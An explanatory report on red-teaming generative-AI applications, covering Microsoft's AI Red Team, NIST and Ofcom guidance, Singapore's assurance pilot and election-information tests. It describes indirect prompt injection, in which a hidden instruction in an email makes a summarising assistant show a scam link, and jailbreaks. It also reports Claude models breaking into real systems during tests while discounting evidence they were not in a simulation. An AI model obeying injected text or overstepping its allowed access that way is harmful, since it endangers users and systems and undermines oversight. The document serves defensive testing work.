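# Red-teaming deployed generative-AI applications, and what non-specialist testers can and cannot find

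## What red-teaming an application means and who does it

Red-teaming a generative-AI application means deliberately searching for ways the product can fail or be misused, with the tester acting as an attacker or an ordinary user. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. The best-known kind is the large language model, which is behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model is one part of the application, which is the whole product that people use, and much of what can go wrong lies in the other parts or in how the developer connected the parts.

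### The parts of an application

A company might give its staff a chatbot that answers questions about expenses, holidays and parental leave. An employee signs in with a *user account*, which determines what she may see, and types a question. *Document retrieval* then searches the company's files for relevant passages. The application combines those passages into one text with her question and the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions on how the model should answer and what it should decline. The *model*, a trained system that the company probably rents from a supplier, generates a reply from that text. *Filters* may check the question on the way in and the reply on the way out. The chatbot may also be able to book leave or email the payroll office through *tools*, connections to other software that each have their own permissions. *Logs* record what happened so that somebody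 can reconstruct a failure.

Suppose a chatbot's retrieval search reaches a folder of salary letters that most staff should not see, and the chatbot accurately summarises one for whoever asks. The application has leaked private data even though the model worked as intended, so testing the model alone would not reveal the problem.

A model's safety therefore depends on the product it is used in. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one language model used both as a creative-writing assistant and as a summariser of patient records. An invented detail that is harmless in a short story could change someone's treatment if it appeared in a medical summary. The systems a model is connected to also matter. A staff chatbot can mislead an employee, and if it has access to email, it can also send something to the wrong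 person.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work on Microsoft's AI Red Team, note that an attack that succeeds against a bare model may not work against the finished product. They add that testers who look only at the model will probably miss weaknesses in the databases, input filters and cloud services around it. Testing the whole application matters more now than when they wrote. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, early generative applications were mostly standalone tools, but current ones often combine several models with outside tools, data and services, so risk depends increasingly on how developers configure these parts and how much access they grant.

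### How red-teaming differs from other tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines AI red-teaming broadly in its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1, July 2024), as a structured exercise that probes an AI system for flaws and vulnerabilities, including inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory outputs. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes it more narrowly in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), as entering prompts into a model to see whether it produces harmful content. That definition would exclude the salary letters. In the glossary to a later pilot study, NIST (2025) limits the term to human testers who stress-test an application's guardrails, which are rules about what the application may and may not tell a user.

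No international standard has yet settled what AI red-teaming means. ISO/IEC, the joint effort of two international standards bodies, has been preparing a specification on it, including definitions, since April 2025. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues (2024) ask whether the practice is defined clearly enough to base regulation on.

The broad sense of red-teaming is the useful one for applications because it includes failures that involve no attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues' testers play both scammers and harmless users who run into trouble by accident. Anyone can red-team an application informally in an afternoon. *Structured red-teaming* adds a written scope, set scenarios, a record of each trial, agreed scoring and follow-up of findings. A *finding* is a record of a failure, the conditions under which it occurred and its likely effect.

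A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items that evaluators score in the same way for every system. Ofcom describes one that the industry and research group MLCommons released in trial form in April 2024, with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm and software to assess the answers. The fixed list makes scores comparable between models, but it can include only harms that somebody has already thought of. Red-teamers can press harder where an early answer looks weak, and they can try something specific to one company's product. However, if two teams attack two chatbots in different ways, their results do not show which chatbot is safer.

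A *penetration test* is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, usually through flaws in its code, network or access controls. A penetration tester hired to examine the staff chatbot would check whether an outsider could reach the document store, but normally not whether the chatbot gives a new mother the wrong leave entitlement. In practice, Bullwinkel and colleagues observe, organisations use the term "AI red-teaming" for work ranging from security assessments with penetration testing to exercises that cover only the generative features. A customer whose supplier mentions "red-teaming" therefore needs to ask which of these the supplier did.

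Routine *quality assurance* checks that a product does what its specification requires, mostly with inputs the developers expect. For example, testers might check that the login works and that a question about expenses brings up the current policy. After launch, companies can add user reports and spot checks, in which reviewers read a random sample of live answers at regular intervals (Ofcom calls spot checks one of the simplest methods and the least rigorous). These methods show how the product handles questions people happen to ask, while red-teamers look for questions nobody has asked yet.

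NIST's pilot study shows how far the methods can diverge on one product. NIST tested applications with fixed prompts, with red-teamers, and with "field testers" who used them in the ordinary way. One application planned meals. The fixed prompts included requests for Fourth of July hamburgers suitable for someone with a nut allergy and for someone with coeliac disease; the red-teamers tried to extract recipes containing forbidden ingredients; the field testers just planned a meal. Another application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, a harmless stand-in for keeping private information private. NIST published these example scores, on a scale where 10 is the greatest risk:

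| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |

The meal planner looked worst under fixed prompts, and the television guide looked worst in ordinary use. The exact numbers are unreliable because the fixed set had eight prompts for meals and only three for television, and the other two columns mix expert labels with testers' own impressions. Still, a team that ran only one of the three tests would have formed a different view of each product.

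### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

*Prompt injection*, a common attack on generative-AI applications, is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. It is possible because the application joins the developer's instructions and outside content into a single text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current models enforce no security boundary between the two. The injection is *indirect* when it arrives in a document, email or web page. The person using the application may then be the victim without ever seeing the injected text.

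The Centre's title compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, for which developers have dependable defences. In December 2025 the agency warned that prompt injection may never have equivalent defences, in remarks that Computer Weekly quoted in *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. In August 2026 the security non-profit OWASP ranked prompt injection first on its list of risks for language-model applications for the third time running, a ranking based more on practitioners' judgement of the danger than on a count of damage done. Infosecurity Magazine notes in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that recorded incidents remain relatively few.

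A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its safeguards should refuse. The user is usually the one misusing the system, as when an employee coaxes a staff chatbot into writing abuse about a colleague. It is an injection if somebody plants a sentence in a shared document that changes what the chatbot tells other people. Specialists do not always distinguish the two terms. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, call one of their tests on a model that accepts images a jailbreak in its title but classify the technique as prompt injection.

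### From military exercises to chatbots

The term "red team" comes from Cold War simulations run by the US Defense Department, in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States and its allies (Ray, *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, 2024). A few decades later, the cybersecurity profession borrowed the term for people who attack a system to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces the term's use in generative AI to both military and cybersecurity practice. Its meaning has widened because a chatbot can do harm without anyone breaking into a system.

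Microsoft's AI Red Team broadened in the same way. The company formed it in 2018 with cybersecurity experts, who at first looked mainly for conventional security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning systems. Meanwhile, a separate group of Microsoft researchers was studying whether generative systems could hurt people through biased or otherwise harmful output, which red teams had not previously had to consider. The two groups joined forces, Ray writes, and added a neuroscientist, a linguist, a national security specialist and others. By mid-2024, the members together spoke 17 languages and played roles ranging from a teenager pulling a prank to a known adversary trying to steal data.

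By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations, covering over 100 products, in a count that starts in 2021. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* gives the breakdown:

| Type of product | Share |
|---|---|
| Apps and features | 45% |
| Models | 24% |
| Plugins (add-ons that extend another product) | 16% |
| Copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) | 15% |

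About three-quarters of the products, then, were something built around a model.

Microsoft says its AI red team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, one and a half times as many as the year before. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative-AI products and features before release. The periods differ and one operation can cover several products, so the comparison is rough. But most of those products and features almost certainly had no operation of their own, even though Microsoft has one of the longest-established AI red teams in the industry. Much of the checking has to fall to the people who build a product, and at smaller companies perhaps to whoever is available.

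### Three kinds of tester

What a test can find depends heavily on the tester, and three kinds of tester are relevant here. A *security specialist* is trained to find weaknesses in software and AI systems. A *domain specialist* has professional knowledge of the application's subject, such as medicine or law. A *non-specialist tester* has neither relevant security training nor professional knowledge of the application's subject.

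For a staff chatbot, a security specialist might test whether one employee's account can access another's records. An employment lawyer could tell when a fluent answer about dismissal is legally wrong. An office worker with no background in security or law can try the questions colleagues would ask, in the words they would use.

Automation does not remove the need for specialists such as lawyers. In a January 2025 post on its red team's work, Microsoft wrote that a language model can judge reasonably well whether a reply contains hate speech or explicit sexual content, but is less reliable on specialised material such as medicine or cybersecurity. Over the year covered by its 2026 report, the company worked with ten outside firms that had general expertise in AI risk and red-teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that knew particular high-severity subjects, including biological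 and chemical weapons. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (2026) says that many of the gravest failures call for subject, language or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully supply. That announcement was promoting a new programme of outside testers, which included gifts to 18 university laboratories, so Microsoft had an interest in making this point, although it is also an awkward admission for a company of its size.

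NIST's Generative AI Profile sorts red-teaming by who takes part, and arrives at four types:

| Type | Who takes part |
|---|---|
| General public | Ordinary people who would use the system or encounter its outputs, and who bring their own experience. They may receive instructions and materials. NIST considers this type more effective with large groups. |
| Expert | Specialists in the subject or in the particular context of use; NIST's examples are medicine, biotech and cybersecurity. |
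| Combination | Experts and members of the public together, for cases where enough specialists are hard to find. Experts might revise or verify prompts that the public testers wrote. |
| Human/AI | Generative AI working with specialist or non-specialist people. This can cost less than people alone, and the two may bring out different kinds of harm. |

NIST wrote this with pre-release testing in mind, but it accepts that red-teaming can also happen after release, and the four types do not depend on the timing. They are guidance on how to staff an exercise, and NIST does not report any experiment comparing them.

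The "expert" type covers both doctors and cybersecurity specialists. That grouping is reasonable for planning recruitment, but anyone reading the results needs to know which experts did the testing, because each group can miss problems the other would catch. A hospital could have a panel of cardiologists test a chatbot for patients and accurately call it expert red-teaming, even if none of them would think to check whether one patient's login opens another patient's file. A team of penetration testers might secure every login but miss a dangerous dosage.

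Whether a tester is a specialist therefore depends on the application and the question. The cardiologist is a domain specialist when she tests the patient chatbot for medical errors, but a non-specialist when she tests a tax-advice application. A payroll clerk with no technical training is the domain specialist for the part of the staff chatbot that explains payslips. The definitions above also leave out some valuable knowledge. A tester who grew up speaking Mongolian may recognise an insult that the security engineer and the lawyer would both miss, yet still count as a non-specialist.

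## Choosing what to test

The staff chatbot could fail in more ways than any team has time to test. Tests can vary by policy, wording, language, and type of account, and the tester can act as an honest employee or a thief. Someone has to choose which tests to run, and the team will probably miss any failure outside that set, however careful the rest of its work is.

### Microsoft's threat model

Microsoft's AI Red Team plans its operations with a *threat model*, a structured description of who might cause a failure, how, and with what result. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' version, the *system* is the model or application under test, and the *actor* is the person the tester plays. *Tactics* are the broad stages of an attack, such as scouting the target, and *techniques* are the methods used at each stage. Microsoft also records *procedures*, the exact steps needed to repeat the attack. The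 *weakness* is the flaw that makes the failure possible, and the *impact* is the harm that follows.

Their worked example is an assistant that summarises a user's email:

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| System | An assistant, built on a language model, that summarises incoming email |
| Actor | A scammer who sends the user a message |
| Tactics and techniques | Indirect prompt injection: the message contains a hidden instruction to the assistant |
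| Weakness | Language models often fail to distinguish the developer's instructions from other text they receive |
| Impact | The assistant shows the user a malicious link, and a click could let the scammer steal data or install harmful software |

The example gives a technique but no tactic. Elsewhere in the paper, Microsoft classifies prompt injection as "defense evasion", a tactic from MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods. The actor is the more useful detail. The user only wanted a summary and the scammer never opens the application, so a team that imagined attackers only as people typing into the assistant would not have thought of this test.

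Real cases can be messier than the table. One attack may combine several techniques, exploit several weaknesses and do more than one kind of harm, and a single weakness may need more than one repair. Microsoft's red team only identifies the risks, and the product teams design the repairs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the impact of an attack and working backwards to how it could happen. For the email assistant, a team would start with a user clicking on a scammer's link because her assistant showed it to her. The team would then ask how the link could get into a summary. It could come from an incoming message, which anyone who knows her address can send, so a tester can try the attack by sending an email that contains such a link.

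A team that starts from techniques might instead use a popular online jailbreak to make the email assistant write an obscene poem, and report that as a success. The failure is real, but the user asked for the poem and nobody else sees it. In Microsoft's experience, starting from impact makes findings more likely to relate to real risks. This is one company's professional judgement, and the paper reports no experiment comparing the two approaches.

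Anticipating harm is often difficult, and a harm that nobody involved thinks of won't be tested. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, which draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, raises the question of who gets to define problematic behaviour. For the staff chatbot, a payroll manager and a new employee would probably write different lists of what it must never do.

### What the system can do and where people use it

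To identify likely impacts, Bullwinkel and colleagues ask what the system can do and where people use it.

Testers can rule out some attacks based on what the model is able to do. If a small model can't understand text in an unusual encoding, for example, an attacker gains nothing by hiding instructions that way. A larger model may understand the same text easily. Larger models also tend to know more about cybersecurity or chemical weapons. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions, which is helpful but may also make them easier to jailbreak.

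Connected tools count as capabilities too, so once the staff chatbot can book leave, the team needs to test whether it will book leave for the wrong person. The team also has to reconsider what to test whenever the supplier replaces the model, because a test that was pointless with the old model may be useful with the new one.

How much a failure matters depends on the setting, as with the model that could either help write stories or summarise patient records. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a system does not have to be among the most advanced to do harm. An old, cheap model can cost a family money by giving an employee the wrong deadline for claiming parental pay. A team can therefore drop a test if the system is incapable of the behaviour being tested, and give it low priority if the behaviour would hurt nobody in that setting.

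### Users who mean no harm

In recent operations, Microsoft's testers have posed as distressed users who had no wish to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. They played someone who had lost a loved one, someone who wanted mental health advice and someone who expressed an intention to self-harm. The testers held whole conversations because a reply that seems kind at first may cause problems several turns later. They were looking for poor safety training, which could damage a user's mental health.

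Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for a harmless user to trigger harmful content by accident than for an attacker to extract the same content on purpose. They do not explain why, but there are good reasons. An attacker knows what the content is, while a user who did not ask for it may take it as advice. Most products also have far more ordinary users than attackers, so a failure that an ordinary question can trigger may happen every day. A test plan that covers only attackers would miss these failures, and Bullwinkel and colleagues complain that most AI safety research assumes hostile intent.

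Failures of this kind are harder to recognise than a leaked password. A reply to a bereaved person might be clumsy, cold or dangerous, and a software engineer may not know which. Microsoft's team has been writing guidelines with colleagues in research and with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines include scenarios to act out, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and possible harms to the user, listed by severity. The paper describes the method but does not report how the chatbots performed.

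The distressed user also fits awkwardly into the threat model. The published entry lists her tactic as "defense evasion", the same label it uses for a hostile prompt injection, although she is not evading anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues admit that frameworks like theirs are often too restrictive, and they encourage other teams to treat the threat model as a set of separable parts. A team testing for accidental harm can reasonably leave the tactics line blank.

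### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The Global AI Assurance Pilot shows how a wider range of organisations choose their tests. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the pilot in February 2025. It brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 *deployers*, which are organisations with a generative-AI application in use or about to launch. Twelve of the applications were for staff and five were for outside users. All but one were already live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users.

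The pilot's rules required an outside firm to test the application, not just the underlying model. Some firms red-teamed, while others used benchmarks, questions written for the product, or simulated conversations. The organisers did not ask to see the results, so the pilot is good evidence of how companies choose tests, but not of whether they choose well.

Each deployer defined the risks that mattered most to it, and the testers took on a subset. The AI Verify Foundation gives these counts by application:

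| Risk | Applications |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate, incomplete or unreliable answers | 15 |
| Breach of rules specific to the use | 9 |
| Harmful content | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 5 |
| Unfair bias | 5 |
| Security | 3 |
| Improper disclosure of data | 3 |
| Too little transparency for users | 1 |

Wrong answers were by far the main worry, shared by most of these deployers. Microsoft's threat model sorts impacts mainly into security, such as stolen data, and safety, such as hateful or dangerous content. A factual mistake doesn't clearly fit either category, so a company that used the two unchanged could miss this risk.

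The low count for security is harder to interpret. Thirteen of the 17 applications used document retrieval, which can bring untrusted text into a model, and OWASP ranks prompt injection as the top risk for such applications. Perhaps the deployers trusted their staff and documents, or perhaps a wrong answer is easier to picture than an attack. Either way, a ranking of the deployer's own concerns does not measure where the product is weakest.

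After choosing a risk, testers need a way to measure it. For a tool that screens job candidates, the team measured unfair bias by comparing outcomes by sex, race and the two combined. For a bank's email-drafting tool, testers counted invented statements and contradictions. Measures with reassuring names can mislead. The AI Verify Foundation warns that "faithfulness", a common score for answers drawn from documents, can mean either that the documents support the answer or only that they do not contradict it. If the staff chatbot says that parental leave is fully paid and the policy does not mention pay, the answer fails under the first meaning but passes under the second.

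In the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, an unnamed speaker says, "Running some tests and computing some numbers, that is the easy part." The hard part, the speaker says, was knowing which tests to run and how to interpret the results. Published lists of risks were long and kept changing, and even technical experts struggled to tell which ones applied to a given product. Many of the applications did work that few people had tried to automate, so there was little precedent for what a bad outcome looked like. The output was also usually free text, which is harder to judge. A fraud detector either catches a fraudulent payment or misses it, but whether a summary is good enough depends on who needs it and for what.

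These decisions took so long that little time remained for the tests themselves, and most firms ran only a few hundred test cases. Thirteen of the 17 participants also had trouble finding or creating suitable test data.

Testers needed subject experts throughout. According to the AI Verify Foundation, experts helped narrow down the risks, choose the measures, label test data or write starting scenarios, check automated scoring, and decide what to do about the results. Participants widely accepted the need for experts in principle but underestimated how much of their time it would take. The bank's testers, for instance, listed limited access to experts as a difficulty, because only people who knew wealth management could tell whether a fluent email to a client was also appropriate and compliant.

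Testers can need local as well as professional knowledge. The software company Fourtitude built a customer-service chatbot for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, where whether an answer was acceptable depended on cultural norms and legal precedent. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), the testing firm AIDX reports that it had difficulty obtaining this knowledge, so Fourtitude supplied prompts from which AIDX could develop its tests.

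Language raises a similar problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a Microsoft model in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch and found that its English safety training carried over surprisingly well. But in the pilot, testers of a manufacturer's internal chatbot warned that safeguards that pass in English can fail in Chinese (AI Verify Foundation, *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm*, 2025). Both findings can be right because the systems were different, so a team whose users write in Chinese should test in Chinese.

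### An airport chatbot and a hospital summariser

Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. The operator first identified what it wanted to protect, which was users' safety, public trust and its own reputation. It then matched these concerns to the categories that PRISM Eval, one of its testing firms, could cover. The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) lists the six categories the operator chose out of 17: misinformation, manipulation, hate and discrimination, illegal activities, exploitation and abuse, and violence. PRISM Eval's software sent about 27,000 hostile prompts, and a language model scored the replies from −2, a complete refusal, to +4, full compliance with detailed harmful information. Replies that scored 3 or more counted as failures.

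A chatbot that refused every request would score perfectly on that scale but be useless to travelers. A second firm, Guardrails AI, simulated about 100 conversations on each topic, imitating real customers. It looked for invented facts, toxic language and *over-refusal*, which is declining a question the chatbot has the information to answer. The team changed its priorities midway through, when patterns began to recur.

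The pilot could not really confirm the choice of risks, although the case study concludes that it did, because tests in six categories cannot show that the other 11 were safe to leave out. The airport judged the scores against its own expectations because there was no accepted standard for how robust a public chatbot should be.

Changi General Hospital had a narrower task with higher stakes. Its application reads reports of colonoscopies and tissue samples, extracts facts such as the number and size of *polyps* (growths in the bowel), and recommends follow-up according to American guidelines. The hospital chose to test for two risks, incorrect summaries and advice that departed from the guidelines. The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) reports that the hospital also doubted whether its existing automatic score agreed with expert judgement. This agreement mattered because the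 hospital hoped eventually to use the application without a person checking every case.

An overall score can hide an error that makes a summary worthless, such as the wrong number of polyps. The hospital and its testing firm, SoftServe, therefore checked eight facts separately in about 100 anonymised reports, comparing each with the answer that medical experts had helped to establish. They also checked the recommendation, with the help of a conventional program that applied the guideline's rules.

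In some cases the application extracted a fact wrongly but still gave the right recommendation, because several criteria can lead to the same advice. Testing only the advice would have missed these errors, and the same mistake might have changed the outcome for a different patient. The accuracy figures are confidential, and the participants acknowledge that 100 reports cannot cover the variety of real ones.

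The hospital's published test design does not include an attacker. This is defensible for an application that staff use on the hospital's own reports, but an airport chatbot open to anyone with a phone needs hostile testing. The hospital has since used the pilot's successor programme to test a second application, which answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis, treatment and doses. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026.

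### What published risk lists help with

The airport started from its own concerns and did not consult a regulatory framework at first. Other participants took a comprehensive list of risks and rated each one for their product. The AI Verify Foundation found that both approaches can work. Starting from specific concerns is often faster, but the team may have to justify its choices afterwards. Working from a list is more reassuring for a company that must answer to a regulator.

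Standard Chartered, the bank with the email-drafting tool, chose two areas from the pilot's list of nine risk areas, internal compliance and trust or reputation. *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) lists the nine beside the bank's own risk types. The consultancy PwC turned the two chosen areas into six qualities it could test in a draft email, including accuracy and freedom from "promissory" language, which might seem to guarantee a client a return.

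A list is useful partly because it shows what a team has left out. The bank chose two of the nine areas to test, and disclosure of confidential data was not one of them, although the tool works from client profiles. The tool masks personal details, which may be a good reason for the omission, but a reviewer who sees the list can ask about it.

PwC took many of its detailed checks from the requirements in the tool's system prompt. Those checks can show whether a draft follows the bank's instructions, but not whether the bank forgot to include one.

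General lists of risks are often too vague to test from. Singapore's Starter Kit for testing applications, for example, covers "undesirable content", but only someone who knows Malaysia can turn that into a test for Fourtitude's chatbot. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) repeat a criticism that popular risk lists are too general for most red-teaming because norms and values differ so much between the places where people use a product.

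Lists also fall behind the technology. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) issued a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks on AI, with a separate index for attacks on agents, systems that take actions as well as produce text. Microsoft's red team had the same problem earlier, when models became more persuasive. It could not rely on existing benchmarks for this, so it designed its own test of whether a model could run a scam by voice.

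NIST has also been working on ways for organisations to design their own tests. Its draft TEVV-Athlon framework, from summer 2026, has four stages for building an assessment around a system's particular risks and objectives, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2026).

### The unpublished NIST exercise

In October 2024, Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public AI testing, and a US government partner used one published list in an exercise during a conference on machine learning and information security. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work for Humane Intelligence, do not name the partner, but press reports identify it as NIST.

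Four model owners submitted systems for the exercise, which targeted office software with functions ranging from generating video to answering questions about documents. The testers came from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier online round, which was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. They worked in two teams and tried to cause failures in six categories of risk. They also had to judge how useful the categories were, because one aim of the event was to assess NIST's Generative AI Profile as a framework for red-teaming.

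WIRED reported in 2025 that the teams had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. NIST never published the completed report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that this was to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing similar studies had already been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. NIST did publish a report in November 2025 on the pilot evaluation that included the online round with the meal planner and the television guide.

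The figure of 139 is hard to interpret without the full report, because readers can't tell how serious the failures were, how many attempts they took or what counted as new, and they can't use it to compare the four submissions. Someone planning a test would probably have learned more from the teams' detailed assessment of the framework, which is also unavailable. Kennedy and colleagues say the exercise tried to address the criticism that risk lists are vague. Testers who had just applied six categories to real office software could have explained which ones helped them find failures and which needed rewriting.

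## Running the tests on the live application

A team that wants results that are easier to interpret than the NIST exercise's 139 failures has to plan the round before anyone types a prompt. Ofcom divides the work into four phases:

1. Form the team, set its objectives and write scenarios.
2. Write prompts and enter them into the system.
3. Analyse the answers and count the harmful ones.
4. Act on the results, and perhaps publish them.

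Ofcom drew these phases from interviews, published research and exercises its staff joined, and offers them as emerging good practice, not formal guidance. Within these phases, a careful round of testing starts with an agreement on access and limits. The testers prepare scenarios, probe by hand, widen the search with automated variations and repeat each trial. They then score the answers, record what happened and report it.

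### Ofcom's estimate of the work

Ofcom invented a case to show how much labour a round can take. A large social media service, which mostly children use, plans to add a chatbot that produces text and images, and its red team looks for content about eating disorders. One persona is a child who comes across such content by accident while asking about food or exercise. Another already has an eating disorder and goes looking for it. The team writes its first prompts by hand, and a language model then turns them into 10,000 variations. Twelve people do the work: one AI specialist, one specialist in the harm and ten technologists. Their time, in working days, adds up as follows:

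| Stage | AI specialist | Harm specialist | Technologists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble the team | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Set objectives and scope | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Develop scenarios | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Run the tests | 5 | 0 | 50 | 55 |
| Analyse the results | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Write the report | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| **Total** | **38** | **33** | **72** | **143** |

Running the tests takes 55 of the 143 days, so a manager who budgets only for that stage covers less than half the job. The estimate includes no time for the harm specialist during the run. That makes sense when software is sending 10,000 prompts, but if a technologist sees a strange reply on the second day, nobody who understands eating disorders is there to judge whether it deserves a closer look.

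These figures are a rough guide to the size of a first exercise. They exclude computing, which Ofcom expects to be a minor cost for most services, and repairs, which depend on what the team finds. Ofcom expects the cost to fall with practice, and accepts that one person testing for a handful of harms can also do useful red-teaming. Published figures for real exercises vary widely. OpenAI invited 50 specialists to test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, while Google's exercises typically last between six weeks and three months.

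### Access and limits

The application's owner and the testers first need to agree on what the testers may do. Outside testers need this in writing because, as Ofcom notes, some developers prohibit red-teaming of their systems and may suspend a tester's account or take legal action. But a company's permission can't override the law. In Britain it is a crime to make or possess sexual images of children, so a team cannot test an image generator by asking for them. Ofcom advises firms to take legal advice where they are unsure.

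The need to protect testers' welfare also limits testing. When Snap, the company behind Snapchat, hired outside hackers to test its image features, the testing platform blurred explicit pictures until a tester chose to see them.

An application with tools can also do damage during the test. If a tester asks the staff chatbot to book a colleague's leave and it does so, the colleague may be marked absent. The usual precaution is to test a separate copy of the application with invented employees and payslips and no connection to the real payroll office.

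Someone has to check that the test copy of the application is separate from live systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. Still, checking what the test environment could reach would have caught the misconfiguration before the tests began.

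### Testing the version people use

A separate copy may also behave differently from the real product, and so may a developer interface, or API, which lets other software send prompts to a model without going through the public website or app. Testers can easily use an API to send thousands of questions automatically. But the public chatbot may have a system prompt, filters or a search function that the API lacks, in which case the testers are measuring a different system from the one the public uses.

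A dispute of this kind followed a test of election information before the US midterms of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the test, which Gardner's non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned from the firm Dewey Digital. The testers put voters' questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google's search engine. By late October they had analysed 151,872 answers about 63 closely contested races.

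One study took its questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions. This is a good way to avoid questions that only a researcher would ask, although people may type differently into a search box than into a chatbot.

In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. Gardner reports such errors in about a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have missed her chance to register.

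The US broadcaster NPR covered the story in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that the testers had done part of their research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The non-profit replied that it had separately checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

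Earlier tests show that the objection can be right. Before three German state elections in 2024, AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, found that between 45% and 60% of Google Gemini's answers through the API were inaccurate. In a browser, the Gemini chatbot blocked election questions so effectively that ordinary users should not have seen those errors. Proof News, a US news outlet, met the same objection that year. For *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, its reporters retried a handful of their questions on the consumer versions. Meta AI and Gemini consistently gave stock answers that were not very informative but, unlike the API answers, were not inaccurate. Anthropic told the reporters that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and, it hoped, the API later.

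Asking the same questions through both routes is the right way to answer Anthropic's objection. But Gardner's summary gives no figures for the comparison, so readers can't tell how many questions it covered or how close "comparable" was. Anthropic said only that some safeguards may have been inactive. The one-in-three figure is probably a fair warning about Claude in October, but it is a less certain measure of what people saw on its website.

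Results from testing an API matter to anyone who builds on it. If a town council built a voter-information chatbot on a supplier's API, it could not assume that the chatbot had the same protections as the supplier's own website. The council would need to test its chatbot through the page residents use.

### What to prepare

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which helped launch the Global AI Assurance Pilot, used the pilot's lessons to write voluntary guidelines. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) covers five risks in applications built on large language models:

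| Risk | What testers look for in the answers |
|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Wrong or invented statements, and unsuitable replies to questions outside the application's subject |
| Bias in decision-making | Systematic differences between groups, or a decision that changes when only a detail such as the person's sex changes |
| Undesirable content | Harmful, illegal or policy-breaking material, how easily a user can get it, and whether the application refuses too much |
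| Data leakage | Sensitive information, how easily a user can get it, and whether the application refuses too much |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | How well the application resists direct and indirect prompt injection |

IMDA mainly intends testing to happen just before release, when developers have finished the application and put its safeguards in place. The version tested is then close to the one users will get, and there is still time to fix problems. IMDA also considers monitoring after release essential. The Starter Kit's red-teaming covers only the content an application produces, so a team that followed it exactly could check every answer the staff chatbot gives and still miss an administrator account with a default password.

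IMDA recommends starting with *output testing*, in which testers check whether the application's answers are acceptable without examining its internal parts. *Component testing* follows, and covers parts such as the filters, the system prompt or the document search. Testers can try a part by itself, or switch it off and see how the answers change.

Suppose the staff chatbot gives the wrong number of days for parental leave. The search may have retrieved last year's policy, or it may have found the right one and the model misinterpreted it. These faults need different repairs, and testers cannot tell from the answer alone which one occurred, but they can find out by testing each component. Component testing can also reveal faults behind correct answers, like those in the hospital's summaries.

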